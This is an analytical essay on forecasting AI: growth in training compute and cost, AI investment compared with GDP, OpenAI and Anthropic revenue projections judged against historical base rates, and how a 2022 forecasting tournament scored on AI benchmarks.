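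This helped Carey, because his comparisons were with past spending, which doesn't set an upper limit. He cited the Manhattan Project at 1% of GDP and NASA during Apollo at about 0.5%. The Manhattan figure divides three years of spending ($2 billion) by one year's GDP, so the project averaged only about a third of a percent of GDP a year. Carey's footnote puts later US spending on nuclear weapons, a technology the country considered vital, at 4.5% of GDP for several years. Using 4.5% instead of 1% would have extended the trend by less than a year.

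Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also judged that the growth rate of training computation could not last long. The report plots the extrapolated cost of a training run against American GDP growing 3% a year. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that many people took OpenAI's finding as a sign that very capable AI was near, though it could support the opposite view. If computation had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would also end sooner.

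### Why the trend slowed

The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the computation used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Brockman's forecast, which Carey had rightly called bold, was wrong.

The trend ended years before cost would have stopped it, for reasons that Carey's check left out. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train by an estimate that forecasters used in 2022. That is less than a thousandth of Carey's limit for a private company. Carey had warned that his figures were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner.

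Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3,000 times as many as for AlphaGo Zero, an average of one doubling every eight months between the two runs. If the 2018 trend had continued, the increase would have been more than 100 million-fold.

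The slower pace also meant that developers used the computation later, when it was much cheaper. Carey expected a company that kept up with the trend to reach about 10²⁷ operations in less than four years, at a cost of $20 billion. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took nearly half that many operations, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million.

### Forecasts of the largest run

In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, which meant spending would double about every six months. According to the reasoning quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she thought several companies were excited enough to pay a few hundred million dollars for promising research results alone.

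For later years, Cotra based her estimate on what a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she guessed that a large technology company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that might transform the economy. The final training run would account for 10% to 50% of a project's total cost, so she settled on $100 billion for a single run by 2040. After that, spending would level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Like Carey, she based this cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, but she counted Apollo as 3.6% of one year's GDP spread over four years, an average of 0.9% a year, which is well above Carey's figure for NASA's peak.

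In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, the median answer was $35 million among superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, and $60 million among experts. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow slowly afterwards, doubling about every 8.4 years until 2050.

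Many forecasters started with the cost of recent runs and multiplied it by a modest factor. They noted that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text might keep models small. Some expected falling chip prices to offset the growth in model size. One team cited Carey's post and calculated that his trend would have raised the cost of the largest run to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

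That calculation was a good reason to reject the 2018 rate of growth, but that rate had already stopped holding, and the calculation had no bearing on slower rates. If the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year from $10 million in 2022, it would have reached only $58 million in 2024, which companies could clearly afford. Comparing the cost with Apollo or GDP could not show how fast spending would grow from then on, which was the more useful question.

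The forecasters also had outdated figures. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about two months before the tournament closed, but did not announce it until March 2023. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $60 million, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low before the year began. Cotra had allowed for such a delay by trying to forecast when companies would complete runs, and she guessed that unpublished models were already two to eight times as large as the biggest published one.

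### What the runs cost

The forecasts for 2024 were several times too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs behind its released models, such as GPT-4.5. Even if the largest run accounted for only half of this, it cost seven times the superforecasters' median forecast and four times the experts'. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that no run would cost $490 million, the estimate for Grok 4, until about 2056.

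Cotra's forecast for 2025 was too high, but by much less. It was $1 billion in 2020 dollars, which after inflation is about two and a half times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra said a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. If costs keep growing at anything like the recent rate, her forecast of $100 billion for 2040 will be too low, because it assumes that spending will double only about every two years.

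Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most computation-heavy training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI calculated that at this rate the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's current estimate of the growth rate is higher, at 3.5-fold a year. That is consistent with other trends, since training computation is growing fivefold a year and chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, which together imply that costs grow about 3.3-fold a year.

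Carey's calculation can be updated with these rates. American GDP is about $32 trillion, so 1% of it is $320 billion. Starting from $490 million in the middle of 2025, a cost that grows 3.5-fold a year would reach that figure around late 2030 and equal all of GDP in 2034. At 2.4-fold a year, the dates would be late 2032 and early 2038. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, made a similar calculation in 2023. Fortune (2024) reports his warning that the hardware for a single model could in theory cost more than American GDP around the mid-2030s. Heim doubted that spending would get that far, and said that to spend even 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

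The starting cost is higher if it includes the full price of the hardware. The $490 million covers electricity and the wear on the chips during the run, but a company that does not rent its chips has to buy all of them first. Grok 4 needed 246 million chip-hours, or about 100,000 chips running for 100 days. Those chips, with cooling and other equipment, would draw about 0.17 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, the hardware cost about $6.5 billion, 13 times the cost of the run. Starting from $6.5 billion would bring each of the dates above forward by two to three years.

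Companies may run into other limits before they run out of money. Training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, training computation could keep growing at the same rate only if companies added chips faster.

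The data may now be out of date again. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, when the most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. At 3.5-fold growth, a run in mid-2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion. Growth may have slowed, but companies publish little about their newest models, and the estimates cover only some of them. Forecasters in 2022 saw a similar plateau just before GPT-4 appeared.

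### Spending outside the final run

Carey's ceilings applied to a single experiment, and no known run has come close to $20 billion. But his reason for choosing that figure did not hold for long. He took it from the research budgets of Amazon and Google, the two largest in the industry, and within eight years much younger companies were spending more than that on computing. According to Epoch AI, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

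Most of this money does not go into the final training runs that produce released models. OpenAI used roughly $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% went to those runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them for customers. The cost of the largest run is therefore a poor guide to how much companies are willing to invest in AI, and a forecaster who considered only single runs would have missed most of the growth.

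Spending on AI is large enough to compare with GDP. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts this year's capital spending on AI by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Axios notes that the cost of computing is falling steeply but use is rising faster, so the superforecasters who thought cheaper chips would hold spending down were only partly right.

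| Spending | Approximate share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, average over three years | 0.3% a year |
| NASA, 1966 | 0.55% |
| Telecom companies, 2000 | 1.2% |
| Hyperscalers, 2026 | 2.2% |
| Hyperscalers, 2027 (forecast) | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons, around 1952 | 4.5% |
| Railways, peak years of the nineteenth century | 5–6% |

The telecom and railway figures are rough, and historians have had to reconstruct nineteenth-century GDP. The hyperscalers' share is also only a rough guide to scale. It includes data centres built in other countries, spending that has little to do with AI, and chips made mostly in Asian factories, whose output does not count towards American GDP. But it leaves out equipment bought by AI companies and smaller data centre operators.

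With these reservations, AI investment has passed Apollo and the telecom boom as a share of national income but is still well below the railways. Anyone who had treated Apollo's share as the most a country could devote to one technology would have been wrong. Congress decided how much to spend on Apollo and expected no revenue from it. The railways are the better comparison because investors paid for them in the hope of profit, as they do with AI, although many railway investors lost their money.

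Extrapolating the trend in total spending has worked well over short periods. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion and projects more than $1 trillion in 2027, about 45% more than in 2026. If spending kept growing at that rate while GDP grew 5% a year, it would reach the railways' share of GDP around 2029.

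The companies' finances may limit spending sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can spend more than they take in for years by borrowing, as Cotra expected them to do, but lenders will want evidence that customers will pay enough for AI to cover the debt.

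## AI company revenue compared with US companies since 1950

Whether AI companies can pay for their computing depends on how fast their revenue grows. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI projected growth that no American company of its size had achieved since at least 1950. In February 2026 two investment researchers at Morgan Stanley used that history to estimate that the projection had less than a 0.1% chance of being met, before considering any evidence about OpenAI itself. Ten months later OpenAI is behind its own targets and would need to grow about 50% a year to meet the projection. Its rival Anthropic has grown much faster than OpenAI projected for itself.

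### The projection and its precedents

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, examined OpenAI's projection that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, a 39-fold increase, or 108% a year. They compared that growth with the growth of US public companies that had sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars, at some point since 1950. For each starting year, they calculated how fast the company's sales grew over the next five years, which gave 18,897 records. The mean was 7.0% a year, and no company had reached 108%.

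They made the same comparison for a later OpenAI projection and for the cloud business of the software company Oracle.

| Forecast | Starting sales | Final sales | Growth needed | Five-year records of similar size | Records that fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024–2029 | $3.7 billion | $145 billion | 108% a year | 18,897 | None |
| OpenAI, 2025–2030 | $13 billion | $200 billion | 72.7% a year | Almost 3,700 | None |
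| Oracle Cloud, fiscal 2025–2030 | $10 billion | $166 billion | 75% a year | 4,385 | None |

Oracle's cloud forecast looks more extreme when compared with the growth of whole companies, because the cloud business is only a division. It brought in 17% of Oracle's $57.4 billion of sales in fiscal 2025. If the division grew as planned and the rest of Oracle stood still, the whole company would grow about 30% a year, which is very fast at that size but far less than the division's 75%. Oracle had also signed contracts for much of the revenue, which Mauboussin and Callahan count in its favour. But that revenue depends on customers being able to pay, and OpenAI is a major customer, so Oracle and OpenAI could both miss their forecasts together.

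A company's projection may also differ from what its managers privately expect. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that AI companies announce enormous plans partly to discourage rivals from investing. They call this speculation, but if it is right, the $145 billion projection is weak evidence even of what OpenAI itself expects.

### Nine and a half standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean. For these growth rates it was 10.6 percentage points, so OpenAI's projection lies

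(108 − 7.0) ÷ 10.6 ≈ 9.5

standard deviations above the mean. If growth rates followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, a result that high would turn up about once in 10²¹ records. Nobody who believed that figure could accept the projection on any realistic amount of evidence.

Mauboussin and Callahan call the outcome extraordinarily unlikely under a normal approximation, but they warn in a note that growth rates don't follow the normal distribution. Real growth rates cluster more tightly around the mean, and extreme values are much more common. About 0.1% of the records, or about 19, show growth of 55% to 60% a year. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation predicts 0.05. Its prediction is therefore wrong by a factor of several hundred at around five standard deviations, and there are no data to measure the error at 9.5 standard deviations.

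The figure of 9.5 standard deviations also depends on the scale used to measure growth. A company's sales can grow by any percentage but can't fall by more than 100%, so analysts often use logarithms of growth. On that scale the projection is roughly 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability from the bell curve is more than a billion times higher. The calculation can show that the projection is far outside ordinary experience, but the probability changes too much with a reasonable change of method to be useful.

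### A probability for something that has never happened

The observed frequency of 108% growth is zero, which can't serve as a starting point either, because under Bayes' rule prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. Mauboussin and Callahan therefore mention two conventional rules for assigning a probability when none of N cases succeeded, 3/N and 1/(N + 2).

The first rule gives an upper limit on p, the probability that each case succeeds. The chance of no success in N independent cases is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e⁻ᵖᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so a record with no successes would be surprising if p were higher, but is compatible with any lower p. The second rule, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, gives an estimate of p. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so zero successes in N cases becomes one in N + 2.

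With N = 18,897, both rules give well under 0.1%. But the rules assume independent cases, and these records overlap. For example, a company with $3 billion in sales in 1990 and $3.2 billion in 1991 has one record for 1990–1995 and another for 1991–1996, which share four of their five years. The 18,897 records come from only 2,229 companies, an average of more than eight per company.

| Cases counted | N | 3/N | 1/(N + 2) |
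|---|---|---|---|
| Every five-year record | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| Every company | 2,229 | 0.13% | 0.045% |
| One company in twenty | 111 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

If N is the number of companies, 2,229, then 3/N is about 0.13%, just above the 0.1% that Mauboussin and Callahan give as a maximum. Even 2,229 is probably too high, because companies that grew during the same years went through the same booms and recessions.

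The last row is an illustration. The class covers all industries, and a steelmaker or grocery chain had almost no chance of growing 39-fold in five years. Adding such companies raises N and lowers the estimate without adding information about software. If one company in twenty was similar enough to OpenAI to be informative, the data would allow a probability of up to 2.7%. Nobody has a good way to choose the one in twenty, so the lack of a precedent supports "well under 3%" more securely than "under 0.1%".

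### Updating on a year of growth

Mauboussin and Callahan treat the base rate as a starting point and give two reasons to raise it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook, though they note that many ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI also expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025, a rise of about 250% in the first of the five years.

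Bayes' rule gives a rough revised probability, which they don't calculate. The starting probability is 0.13%, or odds of about 1 to 740. If half of all companies that go on to grow 39-fold in five years more than triple in the first, the likelihood ratio depends on how often other companies triple in a year. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) reports growth rates for 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019. In a single year, 2.5% of them grew by more than 206%, after inflation. That gives a likelihood ratio of 20 and a revised probability of 2.6%.

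But most of those firms were tiny, and a company with billions of dollars in sales very rarely triples them in a year. If one in 1,000 does, the likelihood ratio is 500 and the probability becomes 40%. Both figures rest on guesses, but they show how much one year of data can raise an estimate that starts from a very low base rate. After 2025, OpenAI also needed slower growth to reach $145 billion, about 83% a year for four years instead of 108% a year for five.

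Mauboussin and Callahan still think the projections improbable, because growth rates vary less among larger companies. In more than 16,400 records, no company that started with $6.5 billion or more in sales has grown 72.7% a year for five years. OpenAI also had a negative free cash flow of $9 billion in 2025, so it could grow this fast only if investors kept supplying capital. It needed new data centres too, and only 8.5% of the 16,000 large projects in Flyvbjerg's database were finished both on time and on budget.

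### Choosing the class by recent growth

Mauboussin and Callahan grouped companies by size, as they had in a 2015 collection of base rates. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, the statisticians Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) tested whether size is a good basis for such classes. For each firm in each year, they found past firms that resembled it in one respect, such as sales, industry or profit margin, and used the distribution of those firms' later growth as the forecast. They then checked where the firm's actual growth fell in that distribution. With a good class, a tenth of all firms should fall in the bottom tenth of their forecasts, half should fall below the middle, and so on.

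Change in operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, was the best single feature for choosing a reference class of companies, and size was clearly worse. Theising's 2024 study, which combined several features, found that past sales growth was also very useful, together with margins, balance-sheet figures and market prices.

| Basis of the class | Average error, one-year forecasts | Average error, three-year forecasts |
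|---|---|---|
| Best combination of features | 0.05 points | 0.16 points |
| All firms in the previous few years | 0.50 points | 1.03 points |
| Size | 0.57 points | 1.14 points |

The errors are average gaps, in percentage points, between the forecast and actual shares of firms at nine marks from the bottom 1% to the top 1%. Sorting companies by size gave slightly worse forecasts than not sorting them, though an error of about one point is small. A method that is right on average over all firms can pass this test and still be badly wrong about an unusual group, such as firms that have just tripled their sales. The test also stops at the top 1%, and the dispute about OpenAI concerns much rarer events.

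The choice of reference class has misled people about large, fast-growing companies before. Theising and two colleagues looked at 43 analysts' forecasts of Amazon's sales growth in 2019, which ranged from 14% to 23%. Only about one company in eight in their reference class had grown as fast as the most optimistic forecast, and they urged the analysts to question their reasons. Amazon's sales then rose 20%. Their class included small companies, whose growth varies more, so a class based on size would have made such fast growth look even rarer.

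Comparing OpenAI with firms of its size gives a very different forecast from comparing it with fast-growing firms. Among US firms of all sizes, 4.4% grew more than 45% a year for five years after inflation, and one in 40 grew more than 63% a year. Growth of 63% a year is about four standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve would predict only three firms in 100,000 above that level. Most of the fast growers started small, since half of the sales figures in the data are below $68 million in early-1980s dollars. A firm growing 63% a year goes from $5 million to $57 million in five years, which takes one successful product and a few hundred customers.

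OpenAI is large, like the companies in the size class, and has recently grown quickly, like the fast-growing small firms. Hardly any past company has been both large and fast-growing, so a class that required both would be nearly empty. Theising found that the best classes admitted any firm that resembled the company in at least one respect. Such a class for OpenAI's 2025–2030 projection might draw half its members from large companies, none of which grew 72.7% a year, and half from firms with fast recent growth. If 5% of the fast growers, about twice the share for all firms, grew 72.7% a year, the probability would be 2.5%. The 3/N rule gives 0.08% for the class of almost 3,700 large-company records.

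All these base rates are too high because they include only companies that survived, which matters for a company that loses billions of dollars a year. A company has a five-year record only if it still reports sales at the end, and Theising and colleagues put the five-year survival rate at 76%. The rest had failed, merged or left the data for some other reason.

The class also leaves out foreign or private companies. One of these, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the closest precedent for OpenAI's projection. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, ByteDance took six years, from 2017 to 2023, to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue, or about 115% a year. It isn't a direct counterexample, because it started below the $2 billion minimum, but the class would have left it out at any size.

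Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up published in May, responds to readers' questions about inflation, the choice of reference class and groundbreaking technologies. It still calls OpenAI's projected growth highly improbable historically, but adds that base rates change over time and that past results don't show the growth to be unachievable. Businesses that depend mainly on intangible assets, such as software, can grow fast. However, companies have not grown this fast since 1950, despite many disruptive inventions. Most of the all-time leaders in sales growth also got there by buying other companies, so the record for growth without acquisitions must be lower than the tables suggest. This makes OpenAI's projection look even more unusual.

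### One named company or any company

The estimates so far are for one company chosen in advance. The chance that at least one company will break the record is much larger, and many arguments about AI concern that chance instead.

The 2,229 companies entered the size class over 75 years, or about 30 a year. If newcomers are exchangeable with them, like the sticks in the earlier argument about records, a single newcomer has a 1 in 2,230 chance (0.045%) of growing faster than all its predecessors. About 300 newcomers will arrive over ten years, and the chance that at least one of them beats the existing record is 300/2,529, or 12%. That 12% covers a record by any margin, so the chance that some company reaches 108% is lower.

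People were discussing OpenAI's projection because the company was already growing faster than almost any other in history, so it was not a random newcomer. Suppose someone in early 2026 thought that if a record-breaker appeared in the next ten years, there was a one-in-four chance it would be OpenAI. Multiplying that by the chance that a record-breaker appears at all gives 3%, about 65 times the figure for a randomly chosen newcomer.

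An investor in OpenAI needs to know the chance that OpenAI will reach a given revenue. It matters little to a government planning for the effects of AI which company earns the revenue, so it needs the chance that any AI company will reach that level, or that all of them together will. A company can lose out to a rival that sells the same thing, which lowers its own chance without affecting the industry's.

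### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Neither company had published full accounts when the comparison was made, so most of the figures are run rates that reporters obtained or executives mentioned. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, You and Bye and the news reports discussed below. The OpenAI figures for the end of 2024 and 2025 are the combined total minus Anthropic's share.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
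|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | |
| End of 2024 | About $5.5 billion | $1 billion |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | |
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | $9 billion |
| End of July or August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | |

In 2025 Epoch AI fitted a curve to OpenAI's run rate since the end of 2023 and found that it was growing 3.2-fold a year. By extrapolating the curve, Epoch correctly predicted that the run rate would exceed $20 billion by the end of 2025.

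Growth was less even in 2026. On 27 April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's user growth was slowing and that it had missed revenue goals. According to *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026), shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 10% the next day. Munster believed the report but thought people were reading too much into it. OpenAI's revenue then grew 50% between the second and third quarters, which supported his view.

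Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing rapidly.

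Anthropic's growth is more remarkable compared with the size class. If its run rate rose smoothly from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, its sales that year were about $3.6 billion, almost exactly the same as OpenAI's in 2024. Growth of 108% a year for five years, a 39-fold increase, would bring its sales to about $143 billion in 2030. None of the 2,229 companies grew that fast. Anthropic's run rate had already reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so it now needs to grow only about 22% a year to reach $143 billion. It could still fall short, but most of the 39-fold increase has already happened, in about a year and a half.

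When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye point out that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, so the $65 billion and $40 billion figures aren't quite comparable, and their sum mixes two accounting methods. The difference has less effect on each company's growth rate, unless the share of its sales made through cloud providers changes.

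Run rates are also less strictly defined than the audited annual sales in the historical records. Forlini notes that a company may calculate its run rate from a quarter, a month or even a single day of revenue. OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it makes the calculation. A growing company's run rate also exceeds its annual sales, which is why OpenAI could have a run rate of $21 billion at the end of a year in which it sold about $13 billion. Anthropic went public in November, so it will have to publish audited figures.

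### The growth OpenAI still needs

OpenAI's projection covers sales over the whole of 2029, which would roughly match its run rate in the middle of that year. To go from $50 billion at the end of November 2026 to $145 billion by mid-2029, it must grow 2.9-fold in about 2.6 years:

2.9^(1/2.6) ≈ 1.5,

or about 50% a year. If it had met its internal target for November, which a 20% shortfall puts at about $62 billion, it would need about 39%. The projection of $200 billion in 2030 requires about 47% a year from today's run rate.

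| Starting point | Time left to 2029 | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 | 5 years | 108% a year |
| Sales of about $13 billion in 2025 | 4 years | 83% a year |
| Run rate of $50 billion, November 2026 | About 2.6 years | About 50% a year |

OpenAI is closer to its projection than the original comparison suggested it could be, but growing 50% a year from $50 billion would also be very hard. Among US firms of all sizes, 7% grew more than 45% a year for three years, and nearly all of those were far smaller. You and Bye consider it natural to assume initially that AI companies will slow towards the 20–30% annual growth of today's technology giants as they reach a similar size. But the two companies' combined growth sped up in 2025 and again in 2026. You and Bye leave open whether it will slow.

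OpenAI may run short of money first. Mauboussin and Callahan cited an expected cash outflow of $17 billion for 2026, but Forlini reports that OpenAI now projects $45 billion. A person familiar with the company's finances told her that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. It is also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

Two flat months are little evidence about the next two and a half years, as the April report showed. But each month without growth raises the growth rate OpenAI needs afterwards, so the odds can fall as well as rise. If its run rate were still $50 billion in November 2027, it would need to grow about 95% a year from then on.

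### Forecasts from causes

In May 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was about $8 billion, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) forecast the company's future run rate from the details of its business. The forecasters separately estimated revenue from consumer subscriptions, business customers, AI agents and developers who pay for direct access to OpenAI's models. They compared ChatGPT's subscriber numbers with those of Netflix and Amazon Prime, and considered threats such as competition from Microsoft and the loss of leading researchers. Their median forecast for mid-2027 was $39 billion, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion.

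OpenAI passed $39 billion about a year early. Its revenue of $50 billion is still inside the forecast interval and would have to grow another 40% by mid-2027 to leave it. FutureSearch gave a wide range, so its forecast can't be called badly wrong. But its median forecast had no AI software engineers on sale by mid-2027 and agents of all kinds bringing in only $3.7 billion. It thought revenue near $70 billion would require agents that could replace human workers. You and Bye attribute much of the growth in 2026 to coding agents, which became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025. FutureSearch was right that agents would drive rapid growth, but it expected them too late.

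Some sceptics think that extrapolating revenue is worthless without such a cause. A restaurant chain with $4 billion in sales that grows 15% a year would match today's American GDP in 64 years, but this isn't evidence that the chain will grow that large. By the same reasoning, the fact that AI revenue would equal world output within a few years at its present growth rate shows only that growth will slow. The revenue so far is compatible with an investment bubble, or with useful software that never becomes anything more. A forecaster who argues that growth will continue has to explain why customers will keep spending more.

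This objection is good against long extrapolations but much weaker against short ones, because past growth helps predict future growth. Gibrat's law, an old rule of thumb in economics, holds that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, but Theising's results contradict it. The objection also applies to the base rate, because someone who says that OpenAI can't grow 108% a year since no company has done so is projecting the past forward without giving a cause.

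Knowing the cause of a trend can also help show how long it might last. You and Bye compare the coding agents with ChatGPT, which took OpenAI from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold a year. If each new ability brings a burst of sales that then levels off, growth depends on how many more abilities are coming and how soon. You and Bye already see a possible slowdown. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, but then took about four months to double again. They caution that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this literally.

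The reported causes of OpenAI's flat autumn are specific to the company. Early testers disliked its new model GPT-6.2, its customers did not increase their spending, and it faced strong competition from Anthropic and Google. These are good reasons to lower the odds that OpenAI will reach $145 billion in 2029, but much weaker reasons to lower forecasts of total spending on AI, since a customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic is still paying for AI.

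## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

One failed forecast may be bad luck. Tournaments are a better test because many people answer the same questions in advance and all the answers are scored later. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that have since occurred, compared with 24.6% from AI experts. Participants also greatly overestimated green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology. In later surveys, people have mostly underestimated AI benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, though some forecasts were too high.

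### The 2022 tournament

The forecasts of training cost described earlier came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The organisers wanted to know whether participants with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast well over a few years held distinctive views about the long run.

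*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process in which participants revised their own forecasts and discussed them in teams. Each team summarised its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

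Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did little to change each other's minds in four months of discussion. On the question of when a single AI system would pass four demanding tests, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could account for that increase. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

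### The reasons the teams gave

One team attributed its disagreement about that date to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members who took the long view noted that people had worked on AI for about 75 years and had made many optimistic predictions that underestimated the difficulties. Another team wrote that the forecasts of AI experts and enthusiasts "have erred on the side of extreme optimism". Some forecasters raised their estimates because recent progress was impressive. According to Hadshar's summary, others usually replied that this "anchors too much on the recent past".

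These arguments use the track record of past predictions about AI as a base rate. Predictions of human-level AI had been failing for decades, but that record is less relevant to how much a test score will rise in two years. Some teams cited contrary evidence, including that AI had often reached milestones sooner than experts expected. One team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

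Another team argued against trusting trends at all, because earlier AI methods had improved quickly and then stalled, and nobody can tell where a curve will flatten while it is still steep. They are right that the timing can't be predicted, but that is equally true of a trend that will flatten next year and one that will flatten in twenty years, so it gives no reason to expect a slowdown soon.

### How the forecasts scored

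By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the 38 asked about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

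| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts, meaning those who answered questions in their own field, gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvement in language models raised all four, so the combined ratio is closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1.

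Including the Olympiad question also exaggerates the miss. It asked when AI would succeed, so the organisers could score it in 2025 only because AI had already done so. Without it, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, which are still low.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

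Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules. One predicts that each quantity will stay at its present value, and the other that its current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

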